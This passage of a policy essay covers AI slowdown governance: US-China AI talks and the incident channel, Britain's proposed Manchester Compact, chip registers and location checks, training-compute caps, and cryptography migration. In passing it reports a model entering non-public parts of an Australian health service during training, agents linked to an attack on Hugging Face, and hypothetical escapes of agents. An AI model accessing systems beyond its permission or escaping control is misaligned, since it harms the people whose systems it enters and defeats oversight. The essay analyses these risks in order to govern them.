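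The AI Act has a similar gap. According to one of its recitals (explanatory notes that help courts interpret it), the rules should not apply to a model that a company uses only for internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product for others or affect people's rights. The Commission might argue that using one model to build the next is essential to the eventual product, but that argument would be weak if the company kept the results to itself. Either way, the Commission would first have to know that the model existed.

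The American export order restricted activity inside a company more than either set of AI rules did. It barred Anthropic's foreign employees from both models, and Commerce restored their access to Mythos 5 only after two weeks. Their American colleagues could keep working, so the order was a poor way to slow research.

On 10 June, two days before Lutnick's letter, Amodei called for compulsory outside testing that would cover automated research as well as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. To close the gap, such testing would have to begin when a company starts using a model internally, as Amodei proposed in November. Companies would also have to tell the government when they start a large training run, or officials would not know when to send testers.

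Governments would then hold details of the most powerful models months before release, when those details are most valuable to a thief. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding sensitive information about models could attract attackers. The testers could reduce this risk by working on the company's premises and leaving the model there.

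## Talks between the United States and China, and Britain's proposed compact

Neither the US Commerce Department nor the European Commission can order a Chinese company to stop training a model in China. If American companies slow down alone, they can do so safely only while they lead. A longer slowdown would need an agreement with China. The American and Chinese governments set up a dialogue on AI in September 2026. Britain hopes for a wider agreement among G20 members in 2027.

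### How long a lead lasts

Suppose the leading country is L months ahead and slows to a fraction f of its rival's pace. The rival then closes 1 − f months of the gap every month, so it catches up after:

L ÷ (1 − f) months

A country with a three-month lead that slowed to half pace would lose the lead in 3 ÷ 0.5, or six months.

| Lead | Time until caught: complete stop | Half pace | Three-quarters pace |
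|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 6.5 months | 6.5 months | 13 months | 26 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |

A gentler slowdown lasts longer but does not delay dangerous capabilities any further. A developer with a three-month lead could work at half pace for six months, making three months' progress, or at three-quarters pace for twelve months, making nine months' progress. Either way, it ends up three months behind schedule, because the total delay always equals the lead. Even a twelve-month lead, the top of Amodei's range for American companies, would provide only one year of the "extra year or two" that he wants for alignment research.

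Most measured leads are shorter than that. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used general benchmark scores to calculate that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a wider gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

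Both figures leave out models that companies have not released. In November, Anthropic's best internal model scored 6.9 points higher than its best public one, and Ivanov found that the best open-weight models had been gaining about 13.3 points a year. If the two scales are comparable, which is uncertain, the internal model adds roughly six months to the American lead. Chinese companies may also be holding back better models, and outsiders do not know how good any such models are.

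### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. For example, a developer could give an American model a million programming problems and train its own model on the answers, which is much cheaper than developing the same ability independently. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms place restrictions on using it to build competing models.

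On 8 September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported. In talks in July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended the practice as a standard technique. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) cites an unnamed American official as saying that Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

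Distillation makes the true lead harder to estimate, because the formula assumes that the rival's pace does not depend on the leader's. Suppose, for illustration, that a third of Chinese progress comes from American models and slows in proportion to theirs. If American companies dropped to half pace, Chinese companies would drop to five-sixths of theirs, and a three-month lead would last nine months instead of six. A developer that depends on copying can also catch up with the leader more easily than overtake it. American officials who blame distillation for the narrow gap therefore have less reason to fear that China would overtake a slower United States.

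### What the two governments agreed in September

President Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Just before the visit, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the talks left out controls on chip exports.

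Each government published its own account of the results, and the two match closely on AI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list, which covers AI in item seven. The governments established a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November, and agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents.

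The White House also said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. That difference does little harm, but a disagreement about what "incident" means would matter more, and neither government defined the word. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

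The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the summit had produced "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) were more positive, because working groups can stop disputes from escalating. The two countries' armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The memorandum may be as useful as the AI channel if an AI system causes a military scare.

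### What the leaders said in November

Bessent described a fuller agenda in a speech on 10 November. According to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. The talks include no commitment to slow AI development (ChinaTechNews, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

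Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it always under human control. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but did not say which. He rejected global regulation of AI the same day, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The United States had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

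A day later, Bessent made the most specific claim, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would go further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. The word "involved" could describe both an officer who studies each target for an hour and one who quickly approves a list of two hundred.

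| Subject | What exists | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Written commitment by both governments | Established; no separate date announced for the November exchange |
| Incident channel | Written commitment by both governments | No public sign that it operates |
| Sharing methods for testing models | Bessent's stated expectation | Not in China's September list |
| Keeping AI under human control | Xi's remark, in China's written account | No definition or means of checking |
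| Joint guardrails | Trump's remark | No details |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent's remark | Not in either side's written statements |

Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). They do not appear to have done so since.

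### What the 1963 hotline could and could not do

People often compare the planned channel to the hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, one long message from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took about twelve hours to reach President Kennedy in readable form. The two governments agreed in June 1963 to set up a direct link, which opened on 30 August, ten months after the crisis. It used teleprinters, not the red telephone of popular imagination. Written messages gave each side time to translate and think, and were less likely to be misunderstood than spoken remarks.

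An annex to the 1963 hotline agreement specified the cable's route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and a backup radio link through Tangier. Engineers then got the hotline working in ten weeks. About ten weeks have passed since the September summit, and each government has published one sentence about the AI channel.

The hotline was most useful when one side needed to explain an action that the other might misread. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft flying towards the ship were only going to investigate.

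A similar message could help after an AI accident. OpenAI says that in June 2026, during training and evaluation, one of its models entered parts of an Australian health statistics service that were not open to the public. Australia is an American ally and had little reason to suspect an attack. If the model had entered a Chinese ministry's network, Beijing might have suspected American intelligence. Christopher LaRoche made this point in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as EconoTimes reports. Without shared criteria for warnings and an understanding of how to respond, a government could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

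But a hotline cannot make anyone send a warning. In April 1986 the Soviet Union had a working link to Washington, yet it did not publicly acknowledge the Chernobyl nuclear accident until two days later, after Swedish instruments had detected the radiation. Governments responded within five months with a treaty requiring states to notify other countries that a nuclear accident could affect. The AI channel has no published equivalent of that duty. A hotline also cannot make the other side answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary.

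A government must also know about an incident before it can send a warning. By its own account, OpenAI took a week to link its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, so Washington could not have sent a prompt warning. For the channel to work, companies would first need to notice incidents, and each government would need rules that make its own companies report them quickly.

The 1963 hotline did not limit weapons or verify promises either; separate treaties did that later. Regular practice may be a more realistic early aim for the AI channel than limits or verification. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. They could begin with a drill in which one side reports a fictional escape by a group of AI agents and the other has an hour to reply, which would show whether the channel was staffed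 even if the drill failed.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that people must always remain in control of AI. Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" built around four guardrails, which appear in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

1. AI does what people want, and they can notice when it goes wrong and intervene.
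2. Developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
4. AI serves good purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December. Britain takes over the group's presidency there and hopes to agree the compact in 2027. It has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

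Burnham acted partly because the institute warned in a letter that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it stressed the uncertainty. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* that the institute also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems. Burnham told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

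The compact does not limit the speed of AI development. Signatories could honour all four guardrails and still race, at least until the first guardrail became impossible to meet. The second and third guardrails would still provide things a slowdown needs. Washington and Beijing could exchange incident reports through the channel between them, and outside experts could check whether companies kept a promise to wait. Burnham suggested that these experts might work inside the AI companies, as METR's team does at Anthropic.

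The MP Liam Byrne welcomed the principles but asked whether companies would accept them, since Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an evaluator's report. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the prime minister replied that some people at the companies had told him governments needed to intervene. Their remarks are encouraging but do not commit the companies to opening their records.

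Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, examines the limits of the prime minister's power. The G20 presidency lets Britain set the agenda and host the meetings. But the G20 decides by consensus, so a single government can block or weaken the text. The group also cannot punish members that ignore what they sign.

However, the members' most recent agreement on AI was to regulate it lightly. In early September all of them, including China and Russia, supported an American framework for doing so, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). The framework favours using existing regulators over creating new ones for AI, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). This does not rule out the compact, because an existing body such as Britain's institute could do the checking. Trump's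 opposition to "any form of robust regulation", which he repeated to foreign leaders in November, is a bigger obstacle.

Britain has brought the United States and China together before. In November 2023 both signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union recognised that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. The declaration created no duties, which made it easier to sign. Britain has no general AI law to offer as a model. According to Business Quarter, Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill. Other governments may therefore ask why they should accept checks that Britain has not yet written into its own law.

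### The case for holding back

In June, Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026). The best argument against an agreement is that it might bind only the side that keeps its word. Suppose both countries promise to move at half pace, and the United States starts three months ahead. If the United States kept its promise but China secretly continued at full pace, China would catch up after six months and be three months ahead after a year. If AI by then gave the leading country a decisive military or economic advantage, the United States might never catch up.

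As in an agreement between companies, early detection would limit the loss. If the United States discovered the cheating after two months, its lead would have shrunk from three months to two, and it could return to full speed. If detection took ten months, China would be two months ahead.

China has its own reasons for suspicion. The Star reports that a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV accused the United States of using safety boundaries to assert control over AI, and singled out Anthropic. Such accusations serve China's interests, but they have some basis. Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety while the United States keeps restricting China's access to chips, which Beijing could see as a request to accept second place.

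The two countries might also want different limits, with American negotiators preferring a limit on speed and Chinese negotiators a limit on capability. If both countries slowed to half pace, China would stay just as far behind in capability but would need six months instead of three to cover that distance, so the American lead would last longer. If they agreed instead on a maximum capability, the United States would reach it first and have to wait, and China would catch up three months later. A compromise might let China catch up on less dangerous abilities while both countries stopped short of full recursive self-improvement.

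### The case for an agreement

The main reason to cooperate is that each country is exposed to the other's mistakes. AI agents that escaped from a laboratory in California could hijack computers in Shanghai, and the reverse is equally possible. Winning the race would not protect either country from such an accident, and racing would make one more likely.

Xi has called for human control of AI at both autumn summits. Some Chinese researchers go further. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) led a group that included people from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and the AI company MiniMax. Their report, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, argues that single countries struggle to control a technology that crosses borders so easily, "yet no nation can remain unaffected". It proposes a system centred on the United Nations and criticises export controls as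 "zero-sum" thinking that makes countries less willing to cooperate.

These statements are some evidence of a shared interest, but, like rival companies' endorsements of Amodei's plan, they are easy to make. Beijing would gain from an American slowdown even if it did not fear AI. The involvement of people from Chinese AI companies is slightly stronger evidence, because their employers would have to follow the rules. A much better test would be whether China let outsiders check its largest training runs. The United States would have to allow the same checks, and its government has not offered them either.

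Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, suggests starting with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive, EconoTimes reports. For example, the two countries could compare how they detect AI agents that communicate in secret. Neither would gain much by cheating, and both could learn whether the other's engineers were willing to talk frankly. Such an exchange might build some of the trust that a slowdown needs, though it would not itself slow AI development.

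The narrow lead also strengthens the case for a deal. If the United States were five years ahead, it could slow down on its own and would have much to lose from a bad agreement. With a lead of three to twelve months, it can't slow down for long by itself or expect to stay far ahead by refusing to negotiate. Under a deal, it would still risk most of that lead by trusting China not to cheat, unless inspectors could detect cheating within a few months.

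## Verifying a slowdown by counting and inspecting chips

To catch cheating within a few months, inspectors need to watch something a country cannot easily hide. Algorithms are easy to hide because they fit on a memory stick, but training a frontier model also takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and come from very few factories. The Taiwanese company TSMC made more than 90% of the world's advanced semiconductors in 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Its newest production lines depend on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Large data centres also use as much electricity as a town and give off heat that satellites can detect.

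Two proposals describe how verification could work. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) outlines a "pause button" that would stop training runs above an agreed size. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades.

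### Following a chip from the factory to the calculation

Verification would start with a register. Under the draft treaty, each country would have 120 days to list every chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would give each cluster's location and the chips' serial numbers, and the country would update it every 90 days. Owners would need approval to move chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction, so nobody could report a working chip as broken and keep using it.

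Location checks would then show whether the chips were where the register said. A trusted server at a known place sends a signal to a chip, which replies with a coded proof of its identity. The delay sets an upper limit on the distance:

maximum distance = signal speed × delay ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from a chip within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel both ways. It therefore cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away. A slow reply proves much less, because the chip might be in China or the network might be busy. Engineers have demonstrated the method on H100s, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

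The large clusters would have to be in declared data centres, where inspectors could compare the chips with the register. The draft treaty suggests inspectors should be able to reach any of these sites within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. The US Commerce Department already does some checks abroad on whether buyers still have the chips they imported, but no country lets foreign inspectors check what its AI companies are training.

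Recording how chips are used is the hardest part, because a chip in the right building could be running a service for customers or training a forbidden model. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe sealing each chip in a tamper-proof box with a small processor to monitor it. The processor would attach a signed receipt to each intermediate result, and the receipts would add up to the total number of operations used to produce a finished model. A simpler method is to license each chip for a fixed number of operations, after which it stops until a regulator issues a new licence. Intel already sells processors with features that it can switch on remotely. But an owner with enough resources might forge the licence, or divide a large training run into small ones that each stay within the rules.

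| Part | Status in December 2026 | Estimated time to deploy | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips | Proposed | 120 days, under the draft treaty | Unclear |
| Location checks by signal delay | Prototyped | As little as 6 months | Under $1 million for software; perhaps $2.5–12.5 million a year for servers |
| Declared data centres | Proposed | 120 days, under the draft treaty | Unclear |
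| Inspections | In use for some exported chips; proposed for training | Unclear | At least as much per smuggled chip found as location checks |
| Licences with a budget of operations | Proposed, with a related product on sale | Within a year | Unclear |
| Tamper-proof records of use | Early research | Several years | Unclear |

The software estimate comes from IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*. The server estimate is based on the figures Transformer reports, 100 to 500 machines at about $25,000 a year each. Both amounts are tiny compared with the price of the chips.

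### How many chips could slip through

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 assessment from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is more cautious. It concludes that location checks would give investigators useful leads at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", but would have serious shortcomings. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner interviewed one of the report's three authors, who had simulated more than ten million scenarios. Inspections never found more smuggled chips per dollar than location checks did in these simulations, but inspectors would still have to follow up suspicious readings.

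An owner with physical access to a chip might also extract the secret key that proves the chip's identity and use it to let another machine answer in the chip's place. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, try to prevent this by recognising each chip from small differences in its hardware. Their prototype identified up to 100% of chips correctly, but only in small tests.

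A treaty can tolerate much less chip smuggling than export controls can, because export controls raise a rival's costs even if some chips get through. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If those chips were all as fast as an H100 and worked together at 40% of their full speed, they could perform 10^26 operations in about a week. Few of them are likely to be in one place, but a register that missed them would leave out enough computing power to train a frontier model. Scher and colleagues therefore want governments to count new chips and also search for existing ones, using electricity records, intelligence and whistleblowers.

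### What Operation Warp Speed adds

Al Ramiah and colleagues use Operation Warp Speed as one of their models. This American programme helped produce Covid vaccines within a year, when development usually takes five to ten. It saved time by running steps in parallel, with companies manufacturing vaccines before regulators had approved them and regulators taking part throughout development. The government used existing agencies and paid companies in advance, with conditions attached, instead of ordering them to cooperate.

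Governments could prepare for a slowdown by paying chip makers to develop tamper-proof records now, while diplomats negotiate, and by setting up the location servers before a treaty requires them. If the research began only after countries had signed, the most useful inspection tool would arrive several years into the agreement. Much of this spending would be worthwhile even if the talks failed, because the same tools would help enforce export controls.

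The comparison with Warp Speed is weaker on motives. Almost everyone wanted a vaccine, and the companies that made one could sell it. A chip maker has little to gain from helping governments limit the use of its products, so public money would have to make up for the lack of a market. Al Ramiah and colleagues also point out that Warp Speed was a national programme in an emergency, while a pause needs countries with different interests to act together.

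### The draft treaty's limits and penalties

The treaty would sort training runs by the number of operations they use.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| More than 10^23 operations of further training on an existing model | Banned |
| Other runs above 10^22 operations | Allowed with approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Up to 10^22 operations | No report needed |

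These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, used about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the maximum. People could keep using existing models, and a technical body could grant exceptions for medicine or self-driving cars.

The limit on undeclared clusters fits the limits on training because someone with a small hidden cluster could break the ban only very slowly. Sixteen H100s running at full speed perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and about two years to reach 10^24.

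For runs that need approval, the developer would submit its code and data beforehand. Inspectors from the United States and China would be at the site, and either country's inspectors could refuse permission. The two countries would also form the treaty's initial Executive Council, each with a veto. These powers give both governments a reason to trust the system, but either could also use them to obstruct the other's harmless projects.

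Countries outside the treaty could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. If a member or an outsider tried to build superintelligence anyway, the others would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could then use other means to disrupt the project. Scher and colleagues compare this with past interventions against countries that broke arms control agreements. This threat would deter a small country more than it would deter China or the United States. If one of those two broke the agreement, the other's realistic response would probably be to resume its own training.

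Scher and colleagues admit that neither government yet has the will to sign such a treaty, and that signing one would mean giving up the American lead. They also accept that governments could abuse the power to monitor researchers, but think a few people in control of superintelligence would be a greater threat to freedom. They suggest starting with smaller measures that build confidence. Even with political support, each side would largely have to trust what the other declared for the first 120 days, while countries compiled their registers. That is longer than the three-month lead that American companies have on some benchmarks.

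### The Chip Security Act and the defence bill

The United States may soon require location checks on advanced chips sent abroad, to stop smuggling rather than to verify a slowdown. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a House committee passed a version in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for these chips. The department could choose among several methods, including location signals and audits.

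In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill's "periodic" audits would let an owner move smuggled chips before the auditors came. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the practical point is sound, since nuclear inspectors rely on short-notice visits for the same reason. The Commerce Department could solve this by choosing audit dates at random.

On 8 December a senior House Republican released an annual defence bill of more than 4,000 pages that includes chip tracking. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that it would also give Congress power over exports of advanced chips and press allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment. The Commerce Department would have to require licences for remote access to AI chips, making it harder for a Chinese company to rent chips abroad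 that it cannot import. The House had not yet voted on the bill. The chairman of the Senate banking committee had signalled support for such measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). In his November essay, Amodei asked for the Chip Security Act and two related bills, as Mowshowitz notes.

Chip makers have resisted the bill's tracking requirements. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, says that Nvidia's own staff told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), and Nvidia did not comment. Nvidia's chief executive,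 Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. But *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) quotes him as telling senators on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled."

Nvidia publicly objects that its chips should contain no back doors, kill switches or spyware. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which campaigns for the bill of the same name, replies that the bill's text says it does not require a kill switch. That answers the legal point but may not reassure foreign customers, who could turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. China's cyber regulator has already questioned Nvidia over alleged location tracking and remote shutdown in its H20 chips (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*).

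China would have the same worry about a treaty that relied on American devices. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore want the tamper-proof hardware to have an open design that engineers from every country could examine. The checks would also have to cover both sides. The Chip Security Act covers only exported chips, so Beijing would learn nothing from it about a data centre in Texas.

Export controls could make a chip register harder to compile. A Chinese company with smuggled chips would have to admit to having them, so negotiators might need to offer an amnesty. The controls also encourage China to build its own chip industry, and inspectors would have to monitor every new manufacturer.

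### Why a fixed cap on training stops working

Even a perfect count of operations would not hold capability steady, because better algorithms get more out of each operation. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year. A cap that starts at 10^26 operations would therefore have to fall:

cap after t years = 10^26 ÷ 6^t

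Scher and colleagues use an earlier estimate of threefold a year, which gives a slower but still steep decline.

| Years after the agreement | Cap if efficiency triples each year | Cap if efficiency grows sixfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

At the sixfold rate, negotiators would have to lower the cap by about 14% every month. The draft treaty lets the head of its technical body change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. Either the United States or China could therefore let capability rise by refusing to agree.

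A cap of 10^26 operations would also start too high. In December, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less training compute than that. He added that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. A regulator who relied on those estimates would have set a cap too high to constrain much of the year's progress.

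Lower limits would last longer but have the same weakness. The draft treaty doesn't require anyone to report a training run of 10^22 operations. If efficiency grew sixfold a year, a run of that size would match one of today's banned runs of 10^24 after about two and a half years. If it grew threefold a year, this would take a little over four years. An undeclared cluster of 16 H100s could then complete in a week the equivalent of a run that the treaty now bans as too dangerous.

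Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel adjust the cap using broad capability tests. If a new model matched an older one with half the operations, for example, the panel could halve the cap. This works for improvements that companies reveal, but a company that kept a better algorithm secret could use it under the old cap until someone noticed how capable its models had become.

### Limiting experiments or limiting chips

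Companies find better algorithms by running experiments, and a limit on the size of each training run doesn't limit how many experiments they can run. Suppose a company has enough chips for 10^27 operations a year and may use no more than 10^25 on any one run. It can still make a hundred runs of the maximum size, each testing a different method. A limit of 2 × 10^26 on its total operations per year would reduce that to twenty.

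Scher and colleagues would restrict the research itself. Their treaty would ban work that advances towards superintelligence, and larger training runs could use only methods on an approved list. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews and whistleblowers. The small number of researchers will help less as AI does more of the research. An experiment on a few chips is also easy to hide, and a single discovery can be very valuable. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed for a given capability about sevenfold, which is more than a year's progress even at the faster rate.

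A limit on total chips would be easier to verify, because inspectors could count machines and read electricity meters without judging whether an experiment was dangerous. It would probably also slow the improvement of algorithms, because AI research needs computing power, which Kaplan calls "perhaps the most important resource" for it. But companies use the same chips to serve their customers. If a company normally used half its chips for customers and half for research, it could turn all its customers away and double the chips it used for research without changing its total.

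A cap on the computing power used for training and experiments would close that gap if inspectors could tell such work from ordinary use. This is difficult during reinforcement learning, when a model produces huge numbers of answers, much as it does for customers, before the developer uses the results to change it. Inspectors would need records from inside the data centre, and the best tools for producing them are still years away.

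For a slowdown of a year or two, a cap on computing power for training and experiments looks better than a cap on the size of single runs. It would slow the search for better algorithms without making governments decide which ideas researchers may pursue. Such a cap would not be enough for a halt of several decades, because even slow improvements in algorithms would eventually make small clusters dangerous. Governments would then have to restrict research or limit finished models by measures such as loss. They could not use those measures to judge beforehand whether a planned run is safe.

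### What nuclear inspectors can measure

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, monitors more than 700 declared facilities. It weighs and tracks uranium and plutonium, films storage areas and studies satellite images. Its inspectors also wipe surfaces for microscopic particles, which can reveal how far someone has enriched uranium even after the material is gone. Al Ramiah and colleagues credit these methods with uncovering undeclared nuclear work in Iran in the early 2000s.

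| | Nuclear inspector | Chip inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Weighs the material | Counts the chips |
| Purpose | Measures enrichment, which shows how close uranium is to weapons grade | Sees the same chip whatever it calculates |
| Past activity | Finds particles | Depends on records |
| Theft | Finds that material is missing | May find nothing, because a thief can copy a model and leave the original |
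| Dangerous amount | Stays roughly constant | Shrinks as algorithms improve |

Chip counts are harder to interpret than uranium stocks because better software can reduce the number of chips needed to train a model of a given capability. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb, and software improvements do not change that amount. Inspectors can use an electricity meter to tell that a data centre was busy, but not whether it was training a new model or running an old one.

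Inspectors would have some advantages in tracking chips rather than uranium. Many countries have uranium in the ground, but very few can make advanced AI chips, and each chip can carry its own serial number. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, nevertheless judges conditions for coordination to be less favourable for AI than for successful arms control on most of eight dimensions. This is one author's qualitative assessment, and some of the disadvantages could shrink if engineers developed better ways to record how chips are used.

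Nuclear inspection also depends on what governments do with the findings. In the 1990s the International Atomic Energy Agency found discrepancies in North Korea's account of its nuclear material. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other countries had more than a decade of warning but did not stop the programme. A country that broke an AI agreement with its chips already installed might need only weeks to train a forbidden model. Scher and colleagues therefore want the chips concentrated in a limited number of places, where other countries could watch them and, if necessary, disable them.

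## Replacing vulnerable cryptography in time

A slowdown helps only if people use the extra time, for example to repair systems before AI can break them. Cryptography was an early test of whether they would. In late 2026 AI companies told the US government that their models had found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. Governments responded by urging organisations to speed up the long-planned replacement of vulnerable cryptography.

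### What public-key cryptography protects

Public-key cryptography has two main uses. Key establishment lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key, even if someone is listening. A browser uses it to set up a private connection to a bank. Digital signatures prove who produced a file and that nobody has altered it. A phone checks its maker's signature before installing an update, so a criminal who could forge that signature could pass off malicious software as genuine.

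These systems rely on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. Multiplying 61 by 53 to get 3,233 takes a moment, but working back from 3,233 to 61 and 53 takes longer. One common system uses products of more than 600 digits. Nobody has proved that reversing such calculations must always be hard. Cryptographers trust them because capable people have tried for decades and failed, and AI can now make many more attempts.

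The original reason to replace these systems was the threat from quantum computers, which would use quantum physics to do certain calculations much faster. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2022) warned that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break the public-key systems in use today. Post-quantum cryptography relies on different mathematics, designed to resist attacks from both quantum and ordinary computers.

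No quantum computer can do this yet, but a spy can copy encrypted messages today and keep them until one can. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) cites the usual name for this, "harvest now, decrypt later". The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed the danger as a simple inequality. Secrets are at risk if:

x + y > z

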